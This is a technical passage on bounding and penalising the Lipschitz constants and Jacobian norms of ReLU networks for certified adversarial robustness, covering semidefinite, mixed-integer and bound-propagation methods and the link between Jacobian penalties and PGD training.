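A weighted average of matrices has a norm no larger than the largest of their norms, so kinks can't raise the maximum. For a ReLU network and an open ball, the local Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among the linear regions that the ball overlaps. Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open region, but the region must be convex, as a ball is. If f is 0 on one ball and 1 on another disjoint ball, its Jacobian is zero on both, but its Lipschitz constant over their union is positive.

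Automatic differentiation can return a matrix outside the generalised Jacobian. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). PyTorch takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 instead of 1 at x = 0. The error arises because both ReLUs switch at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such coincidences affect only a measure-zero set of network parameters.

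### From a local constant to a certified radius

For each rival class, let L(R) be an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of the margin in the ℓ_p ball of radius R around the input. The guarantee in the section on output norms then implies that no perturbation can change the prediction if its ℓ_p norm is smaller than the minimum of min(R, margin/L(R)) over all rival classes.

In the example with an ℓ_∞ attacker, no unit can switch within a radius of 0.05, so L(R) is 0 up to that radius and 2 beyond it. The best certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15, while the true distance is 0.2. The exact L(R) never decreases as R grows, so a developer can find the best R by bisection.

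Computing L at several radii can improve the result. At distance r from x, the margin changes at a rate of at most L(r), so over a distance R it falls by at most

∫₀^R L(r) dr.

In the example this is 2(R − 0.05), which reaches 0.3 at R = 0.2, the true distance.

If a method bounds the p→q norm for all the logits together, the developer must multiply that bound by 2^{1/q*} to bound the margin. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) avoids this factor by multiplying a bound for the hidden layers by the norm of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix.

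Local bounds take more computation at test time than a known global constant, because they need a new calculation for each input.

### Treating unit states as variables

Which units are on depends on the input in a complicated way. Raghunathan and colleagues simplify the problem by ignoring that dependence. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the margin is As, where

A = Wᵀ diag(v).

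Here W is the first weight matrix, v is the difference between two rows of the second, and s contains the slopes of the hidden units. They let each slope take any value between 0 and 1, and bound the gradient's ℓ_1 norm by

max tᵀAs over s in [0, 1]^m and t in [−1, 1]^n,

where m is the number of hidden units and n the number of inputs. The best t for a given s consists of the signs of As, which turns the product into the ℓ_1 norm.

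This maximum doesn't depend on x, so it bounds the norm over every neighbourhood. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call it the formal global Lipschitz constant. It can exceed the true constant because it includes combinations of unit states that no input produces. Fixing the slopes of units that can't switch inside the ball gives a tighter, local bound.

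The maximum occurs at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1. Writing s = (1 + r)/2 turns the slopes into signs r but leaves a constant term. Wang and colleagues multiply that term by one more sign, which doesn't change the maximum because flipping all the signs together has no effect. The maximum is then half the ∞→1 norm of A with its row sums added as an extra column. Computing this norm is NP-hard in general.

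### Replacing signs with unit vectors

The ∞→1 norm of A is the maximum of Σ A_ij t_i r_j over signs t_i and r_j. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product t_i r_j with an inner product. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on the norm. The inner products form a positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal. Maximising a linear function over such matrices is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

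Take the first weight matrix of the two-layer example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its ∞→1 norm is 2, the value of |r₁ + r₂| + |r₁ − r₂| for any signs. For unit vectors the corresponding expression is

‖r₁ + r₂‖_2 + ‖r₁ − r₂‖_2.

If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular, both lengths are √2 and the total is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. No other choice gives a larger total, because the squares of the two lengths always add up to 4. The relaxation therefore overestimates this norm by 41%.

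The relaxation overestimates the norm by at most the factors given earlier, which are Grothendieck's constant (below 1.783) for ∞→1 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 for ∞→2. For ∞→2, the relaxation applies to the squared norm, ‖Ar‖_2² = Σ (AᵀA)_ij r_i r_j. In the example, the columns of A are perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries of AᵀA are zero and the relaxation gives exactly 2.

Wang and colleagues extend both guarantees to networks with one hidden layer. The first factor applies to ℓ_∞ attackers and the second to ℓ_2 attackers. For the margin g, the relaxation with slopes between 0 and 1 gives a bound of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which certifies an ℓ_∞ radius of 0.124. The product of the layers' ℓ_∞ operator norms gives a bound of 4, which certifies a radius of only 0.075.

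They also warn that the problem can be much harder for attackers with p below 2. The case p = 1 is an exception because the norm is then the largest entry of As in absolute value. To maximise an entry's absolute value, we switch on either only the units that contribute positively to it or only those that contribute negatively. Computing both sums of contributions for every entry and taking the largest absolute value gives the exact maximum.

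Raghunathan and colleagues solve one semidefinite program for each pair of classes and reuse the result for every image. The program's dual, a related minimisation problem, gives a valid upper bound for any values of its variables, so the bound holds even before the solver has converged. They trained an MNIST network with this bound in the loss. Its test error was 4.2%, and the certificate guarantees that no ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 can raise the error above 35%.

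### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from different layers, and its ℓ_1 norm is the maximum of a polynomial of higher degree. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, bound that maximum with a sequence of linear programs. As the degree of the programs increases, the bounds become tighter and the programs larger. Their method, LiPopt, covers any input norm whose unit ball can be described by polynomial inequalities, including ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞. It uses missing connections between units to keep the programs small.

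LiPopt has no missing connections to exploit in a fully connected network, and its degree must be at least the number of layers. Wang and colleagues projected that one degree-3 bound would take at least 200 hours on a network with 8 hidden units. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) reports that the degree-3 program ran out of memory on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units. On networks with two layers of 80 units, a semidefinite alternative was faster than LiPopt's degree-3 program and usually gave much better bounds.

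#### LipSDP and the ℓ_2 norm

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids high-degree polynomials by working with changes instead of slopes. Suppose an input change δ alters the input of unit i by z_i and its output by h_i. A ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so

h_i(z_i − h_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for a number Λ and non-negative multipliers λ_i such that, for every δ and h,

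Λ²‖δ‖_2² − ‖output change‖_2² ≥ Σ λ_i h_i(z_i − h_i).

The right side can't be negative for changes that the network can produce, so Λ is an upper bound on the network's ℓ_2 Lipschitz constant. The condition holds exactly when one large matrix is positive semidefinite, and a solver finds the smallest Λ for which this is possible.

For the margin g, z₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ − δ₂, and the output changes by h₁ + h₂ in absolute value. Expanding the squares confirms that

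4‖δ‖_2² − (h₁ + h₂)² = 4 Σ h_i(z_i − h_i) + 2 Σ (z_i − h_i)² + (h₁ − h₂)².

The last two terms are squares, so the condition holds with both multipliers equal to 4 and Λ = 2, which is the exact constant.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of the ∞→2 relaxation, so it has the same approximation guarantee of √(π/2). The two programs gave identical values in their tests, but with 256 hidden units LipSDP took 758 seconds and the direct relaxation took 4.

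GeoLIP extends LipSDP to ℓ_∞ attackers by replacing the limit on ‖δ‖_2 with a separate limit on each coordinate of δ. It works for networks of any depth, although no constant-factor guarantee is known beyond one hidden layer. The table gives bounds for one class score of fully connected MNIST networks under ℓ_∞ attacks. The first column of values gives the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound. Times are averages per class.

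| Hidden layers | Sampled | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product of norms | GeoLIP time | LiPopt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, 16 units | 175 | 185 | 259 | 579 | 22 s | 1,572 s |
| one, 256 units | 307 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 | 71 s | 2,690 s |
| seven, 64 units each | 1,131 | 8,327 | not feasible | 82 million | 330 s | not feasible |

On the smallest network, Wang and colleagues checked every activation pattern and found a maximum of 175, so GeoLIP's bound is only 6% too high. On the deepest network, the bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the product but 7 times the sampled value. Some of the gap between the bound and the sampled value may come from sampling, which can miss the steepest regions.

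Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and colleagues showed that LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of units, can fail to give an upper bound. Fazlyab and colleagues had described it as the most accurate of three LipSDP variants. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per unit, remains valid, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only such multipliers for this reason.

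LipSDP also needs different constraints for other activations. According to *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), rewriting MaxMin (GroupSort with groups of two) as a ReLU network makes the bound too loose to recover MaxMin's Lipschitz constant of 1. The paper derives constraints for GroupSort directly.

#### Making LipSDP faster and local

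The size of LipSDP's matrix grows with the total number of units. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. *ECLipsE* (2024) instead solves a sequence of small problems, so its running time grows linearly with depth. A faster variant uses a closed formula at each layer but gives looser bounds. ECLipsE must first write out a convolutional layer as a large fully connected one.

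All these versions bound the global constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute a local bound over an ℓ_2 ball. They calculate a range of slopes for each unit from the inputs it can receive within the ball, and pass this information from layer to layer. The slope is 1 for a ReLU that stays on and 0 for one that stays off. As the ball shrinks, their bounds approach the spectral norm of the Jacobian at its centre.

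The computation required by the original LipSDP grows polynomially with depth, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states, but is still prohibitive for the deep and wide networks used in practice. The same paper concludes that even the recent versions scale much worse than a product of layer norms. Xu and Sivaranjani incorrectly describe the original LipSDP's growth as exponential in depth.

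### Exact values from mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Jordan and Dimakis use one to find the exact local constant. Their method, LipMIP, represents both the forward pass and the backward pass, with a variable s equal to 0 or 1 for the state of each unit. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, two inequalities link it to s:

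l(1 − s) ≤ z ≤ us.

In the backward pass, each unit multiplies an incoming derivative w by s. If w lies between a and b, the product y = sw satisfies

as ≤ y ≤ bs  and  w − b(1 − s) ≤ y ≤ w − a(1 − s).

These constraints force y = w when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Unlike the earlier relaxations, this program allows only the activation patterns that inputs in the region can produce.

LipMIP covers ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attackers on a single output, and Jordan and Dimakis describe extensions to several outputs and other norms. They compared LipMIP with other methods on two small networks. The first distinguishes the digits 1 and 7 and has three hidden layers of 20 units, and its regions are ℓ_∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second has ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and its region is the unit hypercube. The table gives each method's error relative to the exact constant.

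| Method | Guarantee | Error, digits | Time | Error, hypercube | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | none | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipMIP with fractional s | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
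| Product of norms | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

Fast-Lip, which propagates intervals through the Jacobian, was more accurate than LipSDP in the small balls but much less accurate over the hypercube. This is probably because fewer units can switch in a small ball, which tightens Fast-Lip's local bound but doesn't affect LipSDP's global bound.

CLEVER samples gradients and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate their maximum norm. On the digits its average estimate was 37% too low, and a radius calculated from that estimate would be 59% too large. Neither CLEVER nor random sampling can certify a prediction.

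LipMIP's running time rises steeply with network size. In later tests reported in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), it finished in 16 seconds on a small network with 32 units per hidden layer, but not within 1,000 seconds with 64. The solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound, but on a larger MNIST network its bound after two minutes was more than four times the product of the layer norms.

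Jordan and Dimakis also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the ℓ_1 or ℓ_∞ Lipschitz constant within a factor of d^{1−c} for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Their proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. The factor of 1.783 is consistent with this result because it applies to networks with one hidden layer and compares the relaxation with the maximum over all activation patterns, including those that no input can produce.

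Some relaxations come with conditions that guarantee their bounds are exact. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, derive a test that can show a semidefinite bound equals the true local Lipschitz constant. The semidefinite programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) derives lower and upper bounds from mixed-integer quadratic programs and gives conditions under which both are exact.

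### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

Bound propagation is inexact but can handle larger networks. A forward pass bounds the input of every unit over the ball, showing which units must be on, must be off or could be either. A backward pass then bounds the Jacobian layer by layer. For an undetermined unit, it must bound the product sw, where w is a derivative between a and b and s is a slope between 0 and 1.

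If a is negative and b is positive, interval propagation records only that sw lies between a and b. Shi and colleagues instead keep two linear bounds that depend on w:

a(b − w)/(b − a) ≤ sw ≤ b(w − a)/(b − a).

They prove that no other linear bounds are tighter. On a graph of sw against w, the area between the two lines is half the area of the interval's rectangle. RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, is the special case that uses intervals for such units.

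Linear bounds also preserve relationships between entries of the Jacobian. In the ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.15 around the example input, both units are undetermined. Up to sign, the gradient of g is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). The entries lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds the ℓ_1 norm by 3. Linear propagation also gives 3 at this stage.

Branch and bound improves the result by treating the two states of a unit separately. If the first unit is on, the gradient is (1 + s₂, 1 − s₂). Neither entry can be negative, so linear propagation adds them and s₂ cancels, giving the exact norm of 2. Intervals still give a bound of 2 + 1 = 3. If the first unit is off, both methods give 2. Linear propagation therefore finds the exact constant and certifies the radius of 0.15 after one split, while intervals need a second. The semidefinite relaxation started with a better bound, 2.41, but this falls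 only to 2.31 when the first unit is fixed as on.

Shi and colleagues' implementation covers the ∞→∞ norm. It repeatedly splits the cases with the loosest bounds, choosing which unit to split by estimating how much each split will tighten the bound. The table gives average bounds over 100 test images, with the bounds after splitting in brackets.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear propagation | Time for linear |
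|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (397) | 5 s (52 s) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (5,459) | 8 s (60 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
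| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Linear propagation gives a bound several thousand times smaller than the product on the largest network. Branching greatly tightens the bound for the small fully connected network, but a minute of branching barely changes it for the convolutional network, which has far more units to split.

The remaining bounds are still too large for useful certificates. For a prediction with a margin of 10, a bound of 18,638 on the ∞→∞ norm certifies a radius of 10/(2 × 18,638) ≈ 0.00027, less than a hundredth of the standard 8/255. Recomputing the bound on a smaller ball may raise the certified radius, but not above the radius of that ball.

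*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) still cites the method of Shi and colleagues as nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming while scaling to relatively larger models. A developer can also make the network itself easier to bound. The same paper describes earlier work that clips each ReLU at a trainable upper limit. A unit above its limit has a slope of zero, so, like an inactive unit, it contributes nothing to the Jacobian. Clipping tightened the local Lipschitz bounds and improved certified robustness.

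## Adding the norm to the training loss

Training with a Jacobian penalty needs less than certification does. An estimate that is too low can't prove that a prediction is safe, but reducing it can still make a network less sensitive. In the objective that Roth and colleagues use, each training example contributes

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖J(x)‖_{p→q},

where ℓ is the classification loss, y is the correct label and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

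### The gradient of the penalty

Let u and v be the pair of vectors that attains the norm, so that ‖J‖_{p→q} = uᵀJv. If J changes by a small matrix E, then

‖J + E‖_{p→q} ≥ uᵀ(J + E)v = ‖J‖_{p→q} + uᵀEv,

because the new norm is a maximum over all pairs, including this one. The same inequality holds for −E. If the norm is differentiable at J, the two inequalities together force its first-order change to equal uᵀEv. The gradient with respect to J is therefore the matrix uvᵀ, with u_i v_j in row i and column j. We can hold u and v fixed while differentiating, even though they depend on J.

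For the running matrix, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the gradients are as follows.

| Norm | u | First row of uvᵀ | Second row of uvᵀ | Part of J that shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | every entry, equally |
| 2→2 | (0.42, 0.91) | (0.41, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) | (0.88, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12) | every entry, mostly the first column |
| ∞→∞ | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | the row with the largest ℓ_1 norm |
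| 2→∞ | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | the longest row |
| 1→2 | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.32, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0, 0, 0) | the longest column |
| 1→∞ | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | the largest entry |

The gradient of the 2→∞ norm is the longest row scaled to unit length. Here that row has only one non-zero entry, so the gradient is the same as for 1→∞. Once the entry 3 falls below 2, the first row becomes the longest, and the gradient is ½ in every position of that row and zero elsewhere.

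The ∞→1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry, which makes the zeros negative. Subtracting 0.25 lowers the norm from 7 to 5, where the pair with u = (1, −1) also gives 5. Subtracting more from every entry can't lower the norm further, because the difference between the rows stays the same. At such a tie the norm has no unique gradient, and a small change in J can make the computed gradient jump.

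Training changes J only through the weights. Write the Jacobian of a ReLU network as J = BWA, where W is one layer's weight matrix and A and B are the products of the matrices before and after it. Then uᵀJv = (Bᵀu)ᵀW(Av), and the gradient with respect to W is

(Bᵀu)(Av)ᵀ.

The biases affect J only by switching units on or off, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Two implementations

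The first implementation differentiates uᵀJv directly. This is a form of double backpropagation, because the software must differentiate the result of a backward pass.

```
u, v = power_method(f, x, p, q, K)     # K iterations; treat u and v as constants
g = gradient of dot(u, f(x)) with respect to x
penalty = dot(g, v)                    # equals uᵀJv
total = cross_entropy(f(x), y) + λ * penalty
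change the weights along the negative gradient of total
```

In the third line from the end, g must still depend on the weights. PyTorch, for example, discards this dependence unless the developer sets `create_graph=True`. Without this setting, the penalty has the right value but no effect on training.

The second implementation replaces the derivative with a finite difference, so it needs only ordinary forward and backward passes once v is known.

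```
u, v = power_method(f, x, p, q, K)     # treat v as a constant
change = f(x + ε * v) − f(x)
penalty = norm_q(change) / ε
total = cross_entropy(f(x), y) + λ * penalty
change the weights along the negative gradient of total
```

Roth and colleagues use the squared version, ½λ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖_2², which to first order equals ½λε²‖Jv‖_2². They report that it was slightly more stable numerically than differentiating the Jacobian.

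The two implementations agree if no unit switches between x and x + εv. Otherwise the finite difference measures the average slope between those points. In the running example at x = (−0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3), the second unit is off and the Jacobian has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). With ε = 0.2 and v = (1, 1, 1, 1), the finite difference is (0.8, 0.3), which includes a change in the second output that the Jacobian at x does not capture. With −v the difference is (−0.8, 0). Both v and −v are maximisers, and the random starting vector determines which one the power method returns. A developer could evaluate both and keep the larger change.

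The finite difference also needs gradients through both f(x) and f(x + εv). For a linear model wx + b with w > 0, the change is εw, so the penalty should reduce w and leave b alone. If the developer treats f(x) as a constant, the gradient of the change with respect to b becomes 1, and training lowers b even though b doesn't affect the sensitivity.

Very small values of ε cause rounding errors. Neighbouring numbers near 10 are 1/128 apart in float16 and 1/16 apart in bfloat16, so a small change in a logit of that size can disappear. Roth and colleagues avoid this by setting ε to the attack radius, 1.75 for ℓ_2 and 8/255 for ℓ_∞.

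### Squared norms and the choice of λ

The gradient of ½‖J‖² is ‖J‖uvᵀ, so a squared penalty has a larger gradient on images where ‖J‖ is large. Jacobian norms of 1 and 9 have the same sum as two norms of 5, but their squares add up to 82 instead of 50. The plain norm is closer to the effect of an attack, which grows in proportion to ‖J‖.

For cross-entropy, a first-order argument suggests a value for λ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is s − t, the softmax probabilities minus the vector that marks the correct class. Its ℓ_{q*} norm is at most 2^{1/q*}, the same factor as in the margin bound. An ℓ_p attacker with radius ε can therefore raise the linearised loss by at most

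ε‖Jᵀ(s − t)‖_{p*} ≤ 2^{1/q*} ε‖J‖_{p→q}.

With λ = 2^{1/q*}ε, the regularised loss is an upper bound on the linearised loss under attack.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prove two looser bounds of this kind. For an ℓ_∞ attacker they add ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J. For the running matrix this sum is 7, the same as the ∞→1 norm, but for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 4 and the ∞→1 norm is 2. For an ℓ_2 attacker they replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is easier to compute, and then use the inequality a ≤ ½ + ½a² to obtain

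ε√2‖J‖_F ≤ ½ε + ε‖J‖_F².

The two sides of this inequality are equal only when √2‖J‖_F = 1. The Jacobian of the paper's unregularised MNIST network had an average squared Frobenius norm of 1,280. For a Jacobian of that size and ε = 0.5, the left side is about 25 and the right side is about 640.

Wu and Li recognise that such penalties may be too strong, so they multiply them by a further constant. In the experiments they tabulate, this constant is between 0.02 and 0.2, so the regularised loss is no longer a proven upper bound, even to first order. They show that it stayed above the loss under a PGD attack during training, but PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Even so, on a five-layer network with 1,000 training images, the strongest ℓ_2 setting cut the average squared norm from 1,280 to 3.1 and raised accuracy on unperturbed test images from 89.5% to 93.6%.

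They also bound how much the regularised loss can differ between training and test data. One term of the bound is proportional to the average Jacobian norm on the training set and to √(P/n), where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. This agrees with the idea that smaller Jacobians help a network generalise, but the bound is far too large to be a useful guarantee. In their ℓ_∞ experiment, the lowest average norm is 76.7 and P is about 110,000, which makes this term more than 12,000, while a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3.

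Developers choose λ by experiment. Roth and colleagues searched from 10⁻⁵ to 30 and chose values that gave about the same accuracy on unperturbed images as adversarial training. For their seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, this accuracy was 84.6% with the spectral penalty and 83.0% with the ∞→2 penalty, compared with 93.5% after normal training. They list λ = 0.03 for both penalties. If this λ multiplies the squared finite difference, the coefficient of ½‖J‖² is λε², which is about 0.092 for the spectral penalty and 0.00003 for the ∞→2 penalty. The squared ∞→2 norm can be up to 3,072 times the squared spectral norm on these images, so the two penalties may still be similar in size.

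The norm of the Jacobian also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the network receives pixels divided by a standard deviation s, its Jacobian with respect to those inputs is s times the Jacobian with respect to the original pixels. A developer who copies λ or ε from a paper therefore has to check which scale it refers to.

### Iterations, intervals and cost

Roth and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 iterations of the power method and used 10 for their main networks. Ten iterations take 20 passes through the network, about as many as ten steps of PGD. They say the two kinds of training require equal computation, but give no timings. With ten classes, a developer can instead form J in ten passes, find the exact maximising pair for any norm in the table above, and use double backpropagation for that pair alone.

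In their comparison of penalties on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Tsyganov and colleagues used one product for the Frobenius norm, three in sequence for each norm they estimated with the power method, and five for TwINEst. Hoffman and colleagues used one product, and their training took 1.3 to 2 times the usual computation.

Applying the penalty only at every k-th training step saves more time. With k = 50, Tsyganov and colleagues found that their penalty still improved test accuracy by up to one percentage point, and they describe the extra training time as negligible. This is plausible, since a penalty that takes as long as ten ordinary steps would add only 20% to the total training time. Multiplying λ by 50 would keep the penalty's average strength the same, but the penalty might then dominate the steps in which it appears.

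Reusing the maximiser from an earlier step also saves iterations. This works well for weight matrices, which are the same for every image, but each image has its own Jacobian. Storing v for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 600 megabytes, and random crops and flips would make the stored vectors outdated. Storing u would take only two megabytes, and one backward pass turns it into a new v.

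### Why PGD performs the same updates

Roth and colleagues' theorem concerns adversarial training with the objective

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖_q over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

PGD approximates the maximum in steps. At the point x_k, it computes the gradient of the logit distance with respect to the input and converts it to the dual vector v_{k+1}, the direction of unit ℓ_p norm in which the distance increases fastest. It then moves by αv_{k+1} and projects the result to the nearest point of the ball. The theorem holds for p and q in {1, 2, ∞} when the ball lies inside one linear region and the step size α tends to infinity.

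The proof follows one PGD step.

1. **Projection.** The nearest point x + w minimises ‖w − αv_{k+1} − (x_k − x)‖_2². As α grows, the term −2αwᵀv_{k+1} dominates all others that depend on w. The projection therefore picks the w in the ball that maximises wᵀv_{k+1}. For these three values of p, that is w = εv_{k+1}, so the previous point no longer matters.
2. **Forward pass.** Inside one linear region, f(x + εv_{k+1}) − f(x) = εJv_{k+1}. The gradient of its ℓ_q norm with respect to the logits is the dual vector of Jv_{k+1}. This is the power method's u, since the factor ε cancels.
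3. **Backward pass.** The Jacobian is the same throughout the ball, so backpropagation gives Jᵀu. Its dual vector is the next v, as in the power method.

After the last step, the logit distance is ε‖Jv‖_q. Adversarial training with strength λ therefore has the same objective as a Jacobian penalty with strength λε if both use the same v.

For other values of p, the first step fails because the projection applies the dual formula a second time. With p = 3, the power method takes the square root of each absolute gradient entry, while PGD with very long steps takes the fourth root.

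Ordinary PGD uses much shorter steps. Roth and colleagues used α = ε/5 for adversarial training. When they increased α, robustness improved and then levelled off, even for very large steps, so this condition seems to matter less in practice than the one about linear regions.

### Stopping at the same wrong maximum

The theorem equates the two iterations but doesn't guarantee that either finds the true norm. In the running network, the ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.2 around x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) lies inside one linear region. For q = 1, the largest possible change in the logits is therefore 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. If PGD starts at x + 0.2 · (1, −1, −1, −1), the logits change by (−0.4, 0.6), which has ℓ_1 norm 1.0. The next long step returns to the same point, just as the power method stays at an estimate of 5 when it starts from (1, −1, −1, −1).

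Training on this pair can leave the real problem untouched. The matrix uvᵀ has rows (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1). Subtracting a tenth of it from J gives the rows

(1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (2.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

The estimate falls from 5 to 4.2, but the true ∞→1 norm is still 7. A PGD test from the same starting point would also show an improvement. Both training and testing should therefore use several random starts, or the exact norm when there are few enough classes to compute it.

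PGD must also start from a point other than x. At x′ = x the logit distance is zero and its gradient is undefined, so an attack that starts there may never move.

### Objections to the theorem

The NeurIPS reviewers of Roth and colleagues raised two main objections. Two reviewers doubted that a ball of realistic size, such as 8/255, would fit inside one linear region, and one of them added that the condition would have to hold throughout training. In reply, Roth and colleagues cited their measurements of local linearity, described in the first section, which showed that networks trained on adversarial examples or with the spectral penalty stayed close to linear up to about the training radius. One of the two reviewers found this convincing. The other suggested a theorem that allows a limited number of units to switch, but Roth and colleagues consider this difficult because the effect of a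 switch depends on the weights and on which other units are on.

They also compared the states of the ReLU units at an input and at a noisy copy of it. Both kinds of robust training left more units in the same state near test images than normal training did, but neither made a difference around inputs drawn uniformly at random. This fits the expectation that a penalty at the training images acts mainly near the data.

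These measurements support the approximation for networks that have finished training. They are weaker evidence for the start of training, when the penalty has not yet made the network more linear. Roth and colleagues started regularised training from a normally trained, less linear network. One reviewer asked for the same plots during training, but the published measurements cover only finished networks. Larger attack perturbations were also less aligned with the leading singular vector for every training method.

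The second objection was that practical adversarial training uses cross-entropy, while the theorem requires an ℓ_q distance between logits. Roth and colleagues cited earlier work that uses such distances. A reviewer replied that one of these methods, logit pairing, still generates its adversarial examples in the standard way. The final paper analyses cross-entropy in an appendix, and its experiments use cross-entropy attacks, so here too they test an approximate version of the theorem.

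The two losses can lead to different directions even when the network is exactly linear. If the first class is correct in the running example, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits always points along (−1, 1), so a long ℓ_∞ step leads straight to (1, −1, −1, −1). The ∞→1 iteration can get stuck at this direction, but it is also the direction that reduces the margin most.

A third reviewer thought one dataset was not enough. The final paper also reports similar behaviour on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The meta-reviewer judged the paper by Roth and colleagues favourably and called the analysis thorough.

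### Shrinking all the logits

A network can reduce its Jacobian norm without becoming more robust. If every logit shrinks by a factor of ten, so does every operator norm, but the predicted classes and the distances to the decision boundary stay the same. Only the classification loss counteracts this, because it increases when correct predictions become less confident.

In a ReLU network without biases, a small Jacobian even forces the logits to be small. Wu and Li use the identity f(x) = J(x)x for such networks, which implies

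‖f(x)‖_q ≤ ‖J(x)‖_{p→q}‖x‖_p.

The running example shows when the penalty wins. At x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the margin is 0.1 and the ∞→1 norm is 7. If we multiply the logits by c ≥ 0, the objective becomes

log(1 + e^{−0.1c}) + 7λc.

At c = 0 the first term has slope −0.05 and the second has slope 7λ. If λ is above 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007, the minimum is at c = 0, where both classes have equal probability for every input. A squared penalty has zero slope at c = 0, so it can make c very small but never zero. With either penalty, the ℓ_∞ distance to the decision boundary stays at 0.02 for any positive c.

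The margin divided by the norm of its gradient is a better quantity to monitor than the Jacobian norm alone, because it doesn't change when all the logits shrink by the same factor.

### Sparse gradients

The 1→∞ penalty acts on a single entry of each image's Jacobian, and the 2→∞ penalty acts on a single row. With 1,000 classes and rows of similar norm, one step reduces the sensitivity of one class, and the next step may have to reduce that of another. Penalties on the largest column similarly act on one input at a time. For example, the gradient of Tsyganov and colleagues' penalty, which is the 1→2 norm in the convention used here, acts on the sensitivity to one colour value of each image.

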